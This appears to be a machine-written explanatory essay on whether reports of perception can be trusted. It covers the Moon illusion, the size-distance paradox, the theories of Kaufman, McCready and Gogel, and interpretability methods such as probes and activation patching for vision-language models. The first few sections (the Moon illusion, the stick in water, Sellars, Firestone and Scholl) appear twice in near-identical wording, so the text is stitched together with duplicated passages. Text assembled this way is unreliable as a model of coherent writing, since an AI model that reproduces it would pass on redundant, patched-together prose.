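# Whether a model's report of what it perceives can be trusted when its stored knowledge overrides the percept

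## Percept, knowledge and report

The Moon looks larger to most people near the horizon than overhead, an effect called the Moon illusion. It covers about half a degree of the view wherever it is in the sky, and Oxford University Press' *Essay 6.3 The Moon Illusion* describes a simple test, in which a thumbnail at arm's length roughly hides the Moon in every position. Ross (2019), in *The Sun/Moon Illusion in a Medieval Irish Astronomical Tract*, names the sight of the terrain as the most important factor and adds that there is still no agreed explanation. According to one leading theory, the visual system treats the horizon Moon as farther away and enlarges it accordingly. But when asked, most viewers say that the horizon Moon looks closer than the high one, or about as far away.

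This disagreement does not by itself refute the theory. What viewers say may come from how the Moon looks to them, from what they know about it, or from reasoning that something so big must be near. The same problem arises with AI models that take in pictures and answer in words, because they have also learned a great deal about the world that is not in the picture. The problem is worse when people ask a model about itself, because the model has also learned from human writing what people tend to say about minds and machines.

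### A stick in water

A *percept* is the state that a perceiver's sensory processing produces, before any reasoning about it. *Stored knowledge* is what a person remembers or a model learned in training, rather than what the present scene or image supplies. A *judgement* is a conclusion that the perceiver draws from the percept, stored knowledge or both. A *report* is the answer in words, which may draw on any of these.

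A straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water. Someone who knows about refraction and says "it's straight" is right about the stick but has not described how it looks. A child who says "it's bent" has described the percept accurately, even though the stick is straight. So whether a report is true of the world and whether it is faithful to the percept are separate questions, and checking the report against the stick tests only the first.

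Singpurwalla, in *Soul Division and Mimesis in Republic X*, discusses the passage where Plato has Socrates point out that the same thing looks crooked in water and straight out of it. Measuring gives the right answer, but the thing still looks crooked in the water. Socrates concludes that the soul must have two parts, because one thing cannot believe opposites about the same matter at the same time. The observation holds even if one rejects the divided soul, and it also applies to the Müller-Lyer illusion, a drawing of two equal lines that look unequal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Perception*, people who have seen the drawing before do not believe that the lines are unequal.

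According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought that people who say something looks green are often signalling that they are not sure it is green. They are declining to endorse a claim about the world rather than reporting an inner state. If Sellars is right, saying "it looks bent" instead of "it is bent" does not guarantee that the answer came from the percept.

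Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, observe that people can only infer that a shoe is expensive, but can both see and infer its colour or size. An experiment that changes what people say about colour or size may therefore have changed only their judgement. Not everyone accepts such a clean line between seeing and judging. Clore and Proffitt (2016), in *The myth of pure perception*, call the idea of perception unaffected by cognition untenable. I think the stick example holds on any theory, because the stick still looks bent to a person who has just measured it, whatever went into the percept.

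## Percept, knowledge and report

The Moon looks larger to most people near the horizon than overhead, an effect called the Moon illusion. It covers about half a degree of the view wherever it is in the sky, and a thumbnail at arm's length roughly hides it in every position (Oxford University Press, *Essay 6.3 The Moon Illusion*). Ross (2019), in *The Sun/Moon Illusion in a Medieval Irish Astronomical Tract*, names the sight of the terrain as the most important factor but adds that there is still no agreed explanation. One leading theory holds that the visual system treats the horizon Moon as farther away and therefore enlarges it. But when asked, most viewers say that the horizon Moon looks closer than the high one, or about as far away.

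This disagreement does not by itself refute the theory, because what viewers say may come from how the Moon looks to them, from what they know about it, or from reasoning that something so big must be near. The same problem arises with AI models that answer questions about pictures, since they have learned a great deal about the world that is not in the picture. It gets worse when people ask a model about itself, because the model has also learned from human writing what people tend to say about minds and machines.

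### A stick in water

A *percept* is the state a perceiver's sensory processing produces, before any reasoning about it. *Stored knowledge* is what a person remembers or a model learned in training, as opposed to what the current scene or image supplies. A *judgement* is a conclusion the perceiver draws from the percept, stored knowledge or both. A *report* is the perceiver's answer in words, and it may draw on any of these.

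A straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water. Someone who knows about refraction and says "it's straight" is right about the stick but has not described how it looks. A child who says "it's bent" is wrong about the stick but has accurately reported the percept. So a report can be true of the world and unfaithful to the percept, or the other way round, and checking it against the stick tests only whether it is true.

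Singpurwalla, in *Soul Division and Mimesis in Republic X*, discusses a passage where Plato has Socrates point out that the same thing looks crooked in water and straight out of it. Measuring gives the right answer, but the thing still looks crooked in water. Socrates concludes that the soul must have two parts, because one thing cannot hold opposite beliefs about the same matter at the same time. One can reject the divided soul and still accept that a false appearance can persist after measurement has corrected the belief. The same is true of the Müller-Lyer illusion, a drawing of two equal lines that look unequal. People who have seen the drawing before do not believe their eyes, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Perception*, but the lines still look unequal to them.

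The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that people who say something looks green are signalling that they may have reason to think it is not green. On his account, they are holding back from a claim about the world, which is different from reading off an inner state. If Sellars is right, saying "it looks bent" instead of "it is bent" does not guarantee that the answer came from the percept.

Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, observe that people can only infer that a shoe is expensive, but can both see and infer its colour or size. An experiment that changes what people say about colour or size may therefore have changed only their judgement. Clore and Proffitt (2016), in *The myth of pure perception*, reject such a clean line between seeing and judging, and call the idea of perception unaffected by cognition untenable. The stick case does not depend on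 which side is right, because the stick still looks bent to a person who has just measured it.

Two more terms describe how a report can differ from the percept. An *override* is a report based on stored knowledge that conflicts with the percept, such as answering "straight" when a friend asks how the stick looks. *Response bias* is a tendency to favor one answer for reasons other than a change in the percept. People show it when they say "yes" whenever they are in doubt, or when they answer according to what they guess the experimenter hopes for.

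### How a model answers a question about a picture

A *vision-language model* is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, summarises almost all such models in three steps: encode the input as lists of numbers, reason over those numbers, and decode them into an answer. Suppose the input is a photograph of a strawberry that someone has recoloured blue, and the question "What colour is the strawberry?"

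In the usual design, an image encoder cuts the photograph into small squares, for example 16 pixels by 16, and turns each square into a list of numbers. The encoder then adjusts each list using the others, so that the numbers for a patch of blue skin also reflect the leaves and seeds around it. A small connecting network converts the lists into the format that the language part of the model uses for words. The converted lists and the words of the question then form a single sequence, and each item in it is called a *token*.

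The row now passes through a stack of language layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe each layer as adding something to a running total at every position:

new state = old state + what attention adds + what the feed-forward block adds

Attention consists of many units called heads, which carry information from one position to another, for instance from the patches of the strawberry to the end of the question. The feed-forward block works on each position alone. Researchers often think of it as a memory that matches patterns and adds associated facts to the total, so it is a likely place for "strawberries are red" to enter. The numbers a model computes along the way are its *activations*. They change with every input, whereas the weights, which hold what the model learned, stay fixed after training.

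At the last position, the model converts the final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary and the scores into probabilities. It picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the row and repeats the process. The photograph and the training data therefore both contributed to the answer "blue", and a reader cannot tell from the word alone how much each one did.

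The way developers train these models makes the question more pressing. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes one such model, whose training counts errors only on text tokens. This training improves the encoding of the picture only as far as that helps to predict the right words. When the words are predictable without the picture, as the colour of a strawberry usually is, the training does little to make the model rely on the picture.

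The percept can also be poor. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) criticises the widely used encoders CLIP and SigLIP, which were optimised to match images with captions, for keeping a picture's general meaning but losing texture, local geometry and fine spatial detail. A model with such an encoder might misjudge the lengths of two lines and still report its percept faithfully. This matters especially for visual illusions, which depend on those details.

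It is also not always clear which activations to count as the percept. The encoder's output is the obvious choice, but some models have no separate encoder. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained matched models with and without one and found that the early language layers did the encoder's work when it was missing. They predict that encoder-free models will catch up with the usual design using far less computing than recent flagship models use. In an encoder-free model, there is no sharp boundary where the layers "before any reasoning" end.

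### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers cannot ask a model's activations what they contain, but they can measure them, and they can alter them and watch the answer.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier or regression that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one for colour, a researcher shows the model many pictures of red and blue objects, records the activations at one layer, and fits a formula that separates the two groups. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, writes the formula as w·z + b, where z is the list of activations, w is a list of fitted weights and b is a constant. If the probe also works on new pictures, that layer contains information about colour in an easily readable form. Such simple formulas work surprisingly well. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence that language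 models represent many features as directions in the space of their activations, and a linear probe can find such directions.

A probe can find information in a model that the model does not use. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) note that a vision-language model can answer a question wrongly while the information it needed remains readable in its intermediate states. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out what information it uses.

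*Steering* means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs, to push its behaviour in some direction. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) gives the standard method for finding the pattern, which is to take the difference between the activations under two contrasting conditions. A probe's weights can also serve as the pattern. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports a test in which researchers asked for a brief description of an image, added the probe's direction to the activations and asked again. The descriptions changed in the expected way and remained coherent. This is decent evidence that the direction affects what the model writes, though the added pattern may be stronger than anything a real image produces.

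*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, used it on pictures of recoloured objects such as the blue strawberry. They asked about each picture in two ways: what colour the strawberry is here, and what colour a strawberry usually is. They recorded the activations during the "here" question, ran the "usually" question, and overwrote one component at a time with the recording. Then they measured how far the answer moved from red towards blue:

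restoration = (patched gap − original gap) ÷ (source gap − original gap)

The gap is the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue". If the gap is +4 in the "usually" run, −4 in the "here" run, and −2 after the patch, the restoration is (−2 − 4) ÷ (−4 − 4), or 0.75. This one component therefore carried three quarters of the difference between the two runs. A value of 0 would mean that it carried none.

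*Ablation* switches a component off, typically by setting its output to zero. Patching tests whether a component is enough to produce an answer, while ablation tests whether the answer depends on it. Using patching, Lietzow and colleagues identified a small set of attention heads, between 2.5 and 4.8 per cent of the total. They then ablated the heads in this set that promoted the copied answer, using only cases where the model had answered both questions correctly. Between 68 and 96 per cent of the "usually" answers flipped to the colour in the picture, but at most 7.5 per cent of the "here" answers changed. These models seem to give the colour in the picture by default, while giving the remembered colour depends on particular heads. The contrast was weaker in a check that varied the picture and kept the question fixed, where ablation changed up to 40.6 per cent of the answers about the picture.

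In the same experiment, what the models saw often overrode their stored knowledge. The five models answered correctly 86 to 96 per cent of the time when picture and memory did not conflict. When they were shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are, they were right only 17.7 to 55.7 per cent of the time, because they tended to name the colour in the picture. These figures may not hold for the strongest current systems, since the models had only 3 to 10 billion parameters and the larger version did better in both families where the researchers tested two sizes.

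### Describing a picture and describing oneself

Two questions about whether a model's words can be trusted are easily confused: whether its description of an image matches the image, and whether its description of its own processing matches that processing.

A model can answer correctly but give a misleading explanation of how it reached the answer. Suppose a model is shown a blue strawberry and asked what color strawberries usually are. It correctly answers "red" and explains that it set the picture aside and relied on memory. In two of the three model families that Lietzow and colleagues examined, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the important heads shifted their attention away from the image for this question. In the third, PaliGemma, they attended to the image about as much as before but drew different information from it. The explanation would therefore be roughly right for Qwen-VL and misleading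 for PaliGemma, even though both answers were correct. Checking the explanation, unlike checking the answer, requires measurements inside the model.

A model describing a picture can draw on an encoding of that picture, but a model describing its own processing may have nothing comparable, since no part of the usual design takes the model's own layers as input the way the encoder takes the picture. Only experiments can settle whether some models have nonetheless learned to draw on their internal states when they talk about themselves.

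Neither question requires a model to have experiences. Firestone and Scholl, writing about human vision, define percepts as experiences, but for a model the word means only its internal encoding of an image. Huang and Wang, who borrow a theory of consciousness to study how vision-language models handle concepts, likewise do not claim that the models have subjective experience. Even in people, encoding can occur without experience. Patients with blindsight say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they make reliable guesses about the shapes there. The philosopher David Armstrong counted this as perception, and compared perceptual knowledge to a thermometer, whose reading is connected to the temperature by a law of nature. The question about self-description is whether what a model says about its processing is connected to that processing in a similar way.

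## What Moon viewers say and how it has been explained

The Moon's *visual angle*, the angle between lines drawn from the eye to opposite edges of its disc, averages about 0.52 degrees. *The Moon as a Tiny Bright Disc* (Carbon, 2015) gives a range of 0.49 to 0.55 degrees, which reflects the Moon's changing distance from the Earth over the month. On a given night, the rising Moon's visual angle is about 1.5 per cent smaller than that of the Moon overhead, because the viewer is farther from the rising Moon by roughly the Earth's radius. The image on the retina is about 0.15 millimetres wide in both cases, so the illusion must arise after the light reaches the eye.

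The psychologist Don McCready writes in *The Moon Illusion Explained* that the horizon Moon looks 1.3 to 1.5 times as wide as the high Moon to the average viewer, and up to twice as wide to some. Lloyd Kaufman, a psychologist who studied the illusion for half a century, found a ratio of about two with artificial moons, according to *The Moon Illusion* (1998), York University's summary of a talk he gave there.

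### Two kinds of size

"Larger" can refer to *linear size*, the width in feet or metres, or to *angular size*, the share of the view something takes up. McCready gives the example of a house across the street, 30 feet wide, seen through a nearby window 30 inches wide. The house looks larger than the window in linear size, because it is plainly a whole house, but smaller in angular size, because all of it fits inside the frame.

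Geometry ties an object's real width S and distance D to its visual angle θ: S/D = tan θ. For the Moon, tan θ is about 0.0091, and multiplying this by 384,400 kilometres gives roughly 3,490 kilometres, which is close to the true diameter. Many vision researchers assume that perception follows the same relation:

S′/D′ = tan θ

Here S′ is the object's apparent linear size and D′ is its apparent distance. This *size-distance rule* is known in the literature as the size-distance invariance hypothesis. If the Moon appears to be 100 metres away, it should appear about 91 centimetres wide. Afterimages seem to follow the rule. The patch left after staring at a bright lamp covers a fixed angle, but it looks bigger against a distant wall than against a nearby page.

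The paradox appears when one writes the rule once for the horizon Moon and once for the high Moon, and divides. The angle is the same, so it cancels:

S′(horizon) ÷ S′(high) = D′(horizon) ÷ D′(high)

If the horizon Moon looks 1.5 times as large as the Moon high in the sky, it should also look 1.5 times as far away. People who say it looks larger and closer are giving a size ratio above 1 and a distance ratio below 1, when the two should be equal. Saying it looks larger and equally far away also breaks this rule. This conflict is called the *size-distance paradox*.

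### The answers people give

The psychologist Maurice Hershenson writes that Moon viewers "almost invariably" report that it looks larger and closer at the horizon. Other sources agree that this is the usual answer but differ on how common it is. McCready says that about 90 per cent of people answer either "larger and closer" or "larger and about as far away". Some summaries of the same older research say that 90 per cent answer "larger and closer" alone, and that most of the rest answer "about as far away". Only about 5 per cent seem to answer "larger and farther", as the rule requires. People who say "larger but not closer" are therefore a minority, though on McCready's count they could be a large one.

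People give the same kind of answer about things other than the Moon. Hershenson lists the setting Sun, distant mountains seen across terrain, and several laboratory demonstrations. In one, a playing card moves sideways while a trapezoidal window distorts the apparent depth around it. In another, people look at a still object after watching a rotating spiral. In each case the object covers a fixed visual angle, its surroundings or something seen beforehand alters its apparent distance, and people describe changes in size and distance that break the rule.

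Asking viewers how far away the Moon looks may also influence their answer. McCready (1985), in *On size, distance, and visual angle perception*, discusses the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle surrounded by small circles looks up to 20 per cent wider than an equal circle surrounded by large ones. Both circles are printed on the same page, but when people have to say which one looks closer, some choose the one that looks larger. Similarly, a Moon viewer might form an impression of its distance only when somebody asks.

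### A distance that viewers use without noticing

The leading explanation, the apparent-distance theory, is that the visual system treats the horizon Moon as farther away. Ibn al-Haytham, an eleventh-century Arab scholar, seems to have been the first to develop it in detail. Older versions began with the shape of the sky. Clouds overhead may be five kilometres away while clouds near the horizon can be more than 100, according to Scientific American, so people may treat the sky as a flattened dome with the Moon on its surface.

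In 1962 Kaufman and Irvin Rock based the theory instead on the terrain between the viewer and the horizon. They built a device that made a disc of light appear in the sky, like the Moon seen through a window. According to Nautilus' *Your Brain Can’t Handle the Moon*, neither raising the eyes nor changing the disc's colour or brightness affected the illusion. When Kaufman and Rock blocked the view of the terrain, the illusion vanished. Kaufman later asked the astronaut Ed Lu whether the illusion occurred on the International Space Station, and Lu said no. Test pilots told Kaufman that they saw it only when they flew low.

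These results went against the leading explanation of the time, that raising the eyes makes things look smaller. *The Celestial Vault is Not a Dome* (2023) describes the original finding by Holway and Boring in 1940 that the Moon looked smaller when people raised their eyes to it, but not when they kept their eyes still and tilted their heads back. Kaufman doubted the method because Boring had asked people to compare the Moon with a disc close to them.

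A planetarium offers another check, since visitors have to look up but see no terrain. Kaufman saw no illusion in the Hayden Planetarium in New York. Carbon tested five people in a planetarium in Nuremberg, with the Moon projected at heights of about 3, 45 and 90 degrees. All five gave it the lowest rating on a seven-point size scale at every height. A small illusion could have gone undetected, because nobody could go below the bottom of the scale. The Moon looked small even though the projector was enlarging it by 250 per cent. Carbon suggests that the visual system had taken the nearness of the dome into account, even though the viewers noticed no limit to the sky.

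Defenders of the theory still have to explain why people say "closer". They reply that *registered distance*, the output of an automatic and nonconscious process, can differ from the distance people report. *Visual space perception*, a textbook chapter, says that in Kaufman and Rock's account, registered distance determines how large the Moon looks but not how far away it looks. Oxford University Press's essay, following Edwin Boring, adds that once the surroundings have given the Moon an apparent size, that size becomes a cue to distance. People are most familiar with the Moon when it is high, so when it looks bigger than usual, they take it to be nearer than usual.

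The psychologists Gogel and Mertz developed a related theory. In their theory, viewers perceive the horizon Moon at the distance of the far terrain beside it, which makes it look larger than the high Moon, which has nothing near it and is perceived at a shorter default distance. Viewers then sometimes judge that the larger-looking Moon must be close. Kaufman made a similar distinction in the talk at York University. Viewers may say the Moon "looks larger" because of how they process distance cues, and say it "appears closer" because of a judgement they make about the result. If so, the two statements describe different stages and need not fit into one equation.

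The physiologist J. T. Enright found this hard to accept, because the registered distance would have to determine the Moon's apparent size and then stay "irretrievably locked in the subconscious". This is a serious objection, because the explanation is circular if nobody can report the distance and the only evidence for it is the illusion it is supposed to explain. The philosopher Frances Egan also argued in *The Moon Illusion* (1998) that Kaufman and Rock had over-interpreted their experiments and that the illusion remained unexplained.

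### Kaufman's measurements of distance

Kaufman needed evidence about distance that did not depend on people saying "closer" or "farther". His method relies on *disparity*, the small difference between the images in the two eyes, which shrinks as an object gets farther away. An experimenter can make an artificial moon appear nearer or farther without moving it by changing its disparity.

Kaufman placed an artificial moon beside the real one, and viewers adjusted its binocular disparity until it seemed halfway between themselves and the real Moon. They set it to the equivalent of 9 to 10 metres when the Moon was overhead and about 45 metres when it was on the horizon, which puts the perceived distances of the real Moon at roughly 20 and 90 metres. In a follow-up, people viewed the Moon through optics that varied its disparity, and they adjusted the disparity until the Moon looked half its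 original size. These settings were also consistent with the horizon Moon seeming farther away.

Kaufman and his son James, a physicist at IBM, published experiments of this kind in 2000. The announcement in SpaceNews (2000) describes hundreds of measurements on a hilltop on Long Island, where viewers saw artificial moons against the actual sky. On average, viewers placed the halfway point to a horizon Moon four times farther away than the halfway point to an elevated one. In a second test, they brought an artificial moon closer by changing its disparity and said it appeared to get smaller.

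Before the tests, every participant had expected the larger Moon to look closer. If they had simply acted on that expectation, they would have placed the halfway point nearer for the horizon Moon, but they placed it farther away. The result is therefore much harder to attribute to an answering habit than an ordinary verbal report would be. It also partly meets Enright's objection, since a distance that can guide a person's hand is not completely inaccessible.

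However, the theory predicts a larger illusion than people report. For perceived distances of 20 and 90 metres, the size-distance rule gives the high Moon a width of about 18 centimetres and the horizon Moon about 82. The horizon Moon should then look 4.5 times as large, but people who match its size usually put the ratio between 1.3 and 2. McCready had noticed a similar mismatch with pictures. If a drawing's perspective makes one disc look three times as far away as another, that disc should look three times as wide, but people who adjust such figures until they match typically correct them by only about 20 per cent.

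The halfway settings may not measure distance exactly either. Nobody believes the Moon is 90 metres away, and half of an apparent distance need not be half the number of metres. A disc floating above the landscape could also have led people to judge the distance to part of the terrain instead of to the Moon. The size of the result is therefore less certain than its direction.

### A larger angle

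McCready thinks that most viewers are describing accurately what they see, and that researchers created the paradox by misunderstanding them. When people say that the horizon Moon looks larger, they chiefly mean that it seems to take up more of the view. The size-distance rule has no place for this, because it uses the real visual angle and so assumes that people perceive the angle correctly. McCready replaces it with the perceived visual angle, V′, measured in radians:

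S′/D′ = V′

If the horizon Moon's angular size looks 1.5 times as large as the high Moon's, then the ratio of their apparent linear sizes is 1.5 times the ratio of their apparent distances. Viewers' usual answers then no longer contradict each other.

| Apparent distance of the horizon Moon, compared with the high Moon | Linear size ratio if the angles look equal | Linear size ratio if the horizon angle looks 1.5 times as large |
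|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as far | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Equally far | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 times as far | 0.8 | 1.2 |

With equal angles, only a viewer who says "farther" can consistently say "larger", but with unequal angles, all three answers are consistent with "larger". This flexibility is an advantage, but it also means the equation rules out very little. To test it, researchers have to measure V′ separately, and McCready acknowledged in 1985 that direct measurements were lacking.

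McCready's main evidence is that nearly everyone, when asked to pick a drawing that shows the illusion, chooses one in which the low Moon is wider than the high Moon. Someone who saw the two Moons as equal in angle should choose equal circles. But choosing a drawing is also a report, and a person might choose the wider circle to mean that the Moon looks like a bigger object. Eye movements depend less on how people interpret a question. When people look from one edge of an object to the other, the size of the eye movement should reflect the perceived angle. McCready cites recordings for the Müller-Lyer illusion in which eye movements implied a ratio of up to 1.3 between the perceived angles of equally long lines.

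Brain imaging adds some support. McCready describes a 2006 experiment in which Scott Murray and colleagues showed people a picture of a hallway with two spheres of equal visual angle, one apparently much farther away. The far sphere looked at least 17 per cent larger and activated a larger area of the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. The difference in area closely matched the difference in apparent size, and it did not depend on people describing what they saw. If the Moon illusion works in the same way, McCready may be right that the Moon's perceived angle changes, and Kaufman and Rock may be right that distance cues change it.

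There is less agreement on why the angle looks larger. Frank Restle proposed in 1970 that the Moon's apparent size depends on contrast with its surroundings. The horizon Moon has small things near it, including the narrow gap between it and the skyline, while the high Moon sits in a large empty sky. But the illusion shrinks when people bend over and look at the Moon upside down between their legs, even though the angular sizes of the Moon and its surroundings stay the same. McCready adds that Restle's theory does not explain why contrast would have this effect.

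McCready's own explanation involves the eye muscles. When the eyes focus and converge on something near, its perceived angle shrinks, and McCready proposes that this helps people to turn their heads by the right amount, because the head rotates around an axis about 15 centimetres behind the eyes. The proposed equation is:

V′/V = D ÷ (D + 15 cm)

Here V is the real visual angle and D is the distance for which the eyes are set. If the eyes are set for a great distance when someone looks at the horizon Moon, the ratio is close to 1. For the high Moon to look two thirds as wide, the ratio has to be about 0.67, which requires the eyes to be set for only 30 centimetres. Even the weaker illusion of 1.3 requires 50 centimetres. People looking at the night sky have no obvious reason to set their eyes for reading distance, so the equation is not enough in its simple form. McCready says that it needs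 modifying and that the ratio may rise above 1 for a while when the eyes adjust to something far away, so part of the illusion could come from the horizon Moon looking too wide.

McCready's theory also does little to explain the Kaufmans' second test. It correctly predicts that the artificial moon should seem to shrink as it comes closer, because the viewers' eyes would turn inward. But at 20 metres, the predicted shrinkage is less than 1 per cent.

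### What viewers know about the Moon

Another explanation is that the horizon Moon does appear farther away at some level, but viewers discount this because they know the Moon does not move away from the Earth as it sinks. Whether they say "closer" or "about the same" would then depend on how they tend to answer. In the terms of the previous section, their reports would combine an override with response bias.

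Some popular summaries credit this explanation to a 2007 paper by Kaufman and colleagues, *Perceptual distance and the moon illusion*. Nautilus, whose writer interviewed Kaufman, describes a more limited argument. The traditional account of the paradox is a chain of perceptions in which the Moon looks farther away because of the terrain, larger because it looks farther away, and closer because it looks larger. Kaufman objected that "perceptions do not cause perceptions". One or more of the steps may be a conscious judgement, or all the impressions may come from a network of unconscious processes. Judgement could therefore influence viewers' answers, but the argument does not require viewers to reason that the Moon cannot have moved, and it does not establish that they have a response bias.

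The explanation also does not account for the usual answer, "closer". People who relied on knowing that the Moon stays at the same distance should say "about as far away". To say "closer", they need some other belief, such as that things that look unusually big are usually near. The participants in the Kaufmans' tests evidently expected something like this. Knowledge about the Moon also cannot explain the playing card or the spiral, where people break the size-distance rule in much the same way.

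So the usual answer could come from an inference without being the kind of override the popular version describes. Researchers could test this by changing what people expect without changing their view of the Moon. If the distance reports changed but the halfway settings did not, the expectation would probably be affecting the answer.

### Matching the Moon with a disc

The size people report can also depend on the task. Ducre, Horenziak and colleagues (2026), in *Why does the moon appear larger on the horizon?*, asked 175 people which of a set of circular probes matched the size of the Moon, both when it was low and when it was higher. For the horizon Moon, people chose probes that implied a visual angle 4.1 times the real one. The usual ratio of 1.3 to 1.5 is a different measure, because it compares the horizon Moon with the high Moon. The overestimate shrank by roughly a fifth each time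 the Moon's height in degrees doubled.

The same people then held the probes up against the Moon and adjusted them until they matched. The illusion disappeared, although people still overestimated the horizon Moon's angle by a factor of 1.96. The overestimate now grew very slightly with height instead of shrinking.

A factor of 4.1 is difficult to interpret as a perceived angle. McCready thought in 1985 that even a factor of 2 was quite unlikely. The people choosing probes may have been matching something besides the angle, and a further experiment by Ducre and colleagues also suggests this. They asked 140 people to match objects 15 to 152 metres away on the Stanford campus. People overestimated the angles by an average factor of 1.71 when they matched by eye, but only 1.07 when they held up the probes. They were mostly unaware that they were overestimating.

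In the matches by eye, the overestimate grew as distance to the power 0.37. The power would be 0 if people had matched the angle alone, and 1 if they had matched linear size with a probe at a fixed distance and judged the distances correctly. The intermediate result may mean that people compromised between the two kinds of size, or that they matched linear size but underestimated the longer distances. Either way, an instruction to match "the size" leaves them some choice about what to match.

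It is not yet clear why the illusion disappeared when people held up the probe. Holding a disc against the Moon allows a direct comparison of angles, but it can also hide the terrain. In the announcement carried by SpaceNews, Kaufman recommended a similar trick, looking at the horizon Moon through a tube or between pinched fingers, which makes it suddenly appear small. Participants also closed one eye to adjust the probe. Ducre and colleagues think this matters because they found that disparity increased with the Moon's height and predicted the illusion. Kaufman had dismissed an earlier theory based on disparity because people with only one eye can also see the illusion. Until someone varies these conditions one at a time, we can't tell whether the Moon looked different to people while they held up the probe or whether they only had a better way of measuring it.

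## How knowledge and answering habits enter a report of what is seen

When people say how far away something looks, they may be partly describing what they see and partly working out where the object must be. *A Two-Process Theory of the Response to Size and Distance* (1987), by Walter Gogel and José Aparecido Da Silva, treats a spoken answer about distance as a blend of a perceived distance and an inferred one. The theory expresses this blend as an equation, so one can calculate which answers it allows.

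### One answer from two sources

The first process is perceptual and gives an object an apparent distance D′ and an apparent size S′. The second is a piece of reasoning. If the object is familiar, the person also has an expected size for it, S_c, and may notice that it looks too big or too small. The person can then infer a corrected distance, D_c:

D_c = D′ × (S_c ÷ S′)

This follows from the size-distance rule. The object covers a fixed angle, so if it is really half as large as it looks, it has to be half as far away as it looks. The distance that the person reports, D_R, lies somewhere between the perceived distance and the inferred one:

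D_R = aD′ + (1 − a)D_c

The weight a runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the person reports only the percept, and at 0, only the inference.

Gogel and Da Silva use the example of a playing card, which is about 9 centimetres tall. Suppose someone looks at one with a single eye in a dark room, where little indicates its distance. To keep the arithmetic easy, say it appears to be 2 metres away and 18 centimetres tall. The person knows that cards are half that height, so they infer a distance of 2 × (9 ÷ 18), or 1 metre. If the perceived and inferred distances get equal weight, the person reports 1.5 metres, which matches neither.

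An ordinary card at 1 metre and a trick card twice the size at 2 metres cover the same angle, so in this room they could look exactly alike. The person would correct both reports the same way. The correction would make the report more accurate for the ordinary card and less accurate for the trick card, but in both cases it would move the report away from the percept.

The percept also can't be recovered from the answer alone. Someone would report 1.5 metres if the card appeared 1.5 metres away and they made no inference, if it appeared 2 metres away and they weighted both sources equally, or if it appeared 3 metres away and they gave the percept a weight of only a quarter.

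Gogel's way around this was to ask people about movement instead of distance. When the head moves sideways, the direction of a stationary object changes, and it changes more for near objects than for far ones. The visual system has to combine this change with the object's apparent distance to determine whether the object itself has moved. If the apparent distance is wrong, a stationary object seems to move:

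apparent movement = K × (1 − D′ ÷ D)

Here K is how far the head moves and D is the real distance. If a card is 1 metre away but looks 2 metres away, a head movement of 10 centimetres gives 10 × (1 − 2), or −10 centimetres, so the card seems to slide 10 centimetres in the opposite direction. A card that looked nearer than it was would seem to move with the head. The experimenter can also move the card until the person says it is standing still. In this example, that happens when the card travels 5 centimetres in the same direction as the head. Dividing the head movement by the change in the card's direction, in radians, gives the apparent distance of 2 metres.

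When people are asked about distance, they may use everything they know about it. But they cannot work out from a playing card's height which way it will seem to slide unless they understand the geometry and guess what the experimenter is measuring. Their answers about movement should therefore follow D′, though these also depend on people registering their own head movements correctly. People who know that the card is screwed to the wall may also hesitate to say it moved, so it is better to use an object that sometimes does move.

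### The correction applied to the Moon

One can try these equations on the Moon, as an illustration, with the perceived distances of about 90 and 20 metres that Kaufman's halfway settings imply, and the matching widths of 0.82 metres for the horizon Moon and 0.18 metres for the high Moon. The Moon has no familiar size in the way that a card does, but people are most used to seeing it high in the sky, so 0.18 metres is a reasonable guess at what they expect. The corrected distance of the horizon Moon is then:

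D_c = 90 × (0.18 ÷ 0.82) ≈ 20 metres

The high Moon already has its expected size, so its reported distance stays at 20 metres. The horizon Moon's reported distance is between 20 and 90 metres, depending on a, and is 55 metres with equal weights. A viewer who relies entirely on the inference puts both Moons at 20 metres and says "about as far away". The correction can therefore explain why so few people say "farther", but not why most say "closer", because the horizon Moon's reported distance is never less than 20 metres, whatever the value of a.

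Choosing a different expected size does not solve this. Both Moons cover the same angle, so any single expected size puts them at the same inferred distance. If a is also the same for both, the horizon Moon always comes out farther, by a × 70 metres. The order can reverse only if viewers weight the inference differently for the two Moons, which would itself need explaining.

To say "closer", viewers must make a further inference from how large the Moon looks. Perhaps they notice its size but not the distance that produced it, and assume that it is as far away as usual. They would then start from 20 metres instead of 90 and arrive at 20 × (0.18 ÷ 0.82), or about 4 metres. Nobody would seriously estimate 4 metres, but the error is in the right direction. Kaufman and Rock's defenders propose roughly this when they say that viewers use a distance they cannot report.

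McCready's theory explains more directly why viewers report the horizon Moon as closer. Suppose the horizon Moon's angle looks 1.5 times as large and both Moons appear 20 metres away. The horizon Moon then appears 0.27 metres wide, and the correction gives 20 × (0.18 ÷ 0.27), or about 13 metres. The theory doesn't require viewers to lose track of a distance, but it assumes equal perceived distances, which conflicts with Kaufman's settings. If the horizon Moon appears 90 metres away, viewers will report it as closer than 20 metres only if they give the percept a weight of less than about 9 per cent.

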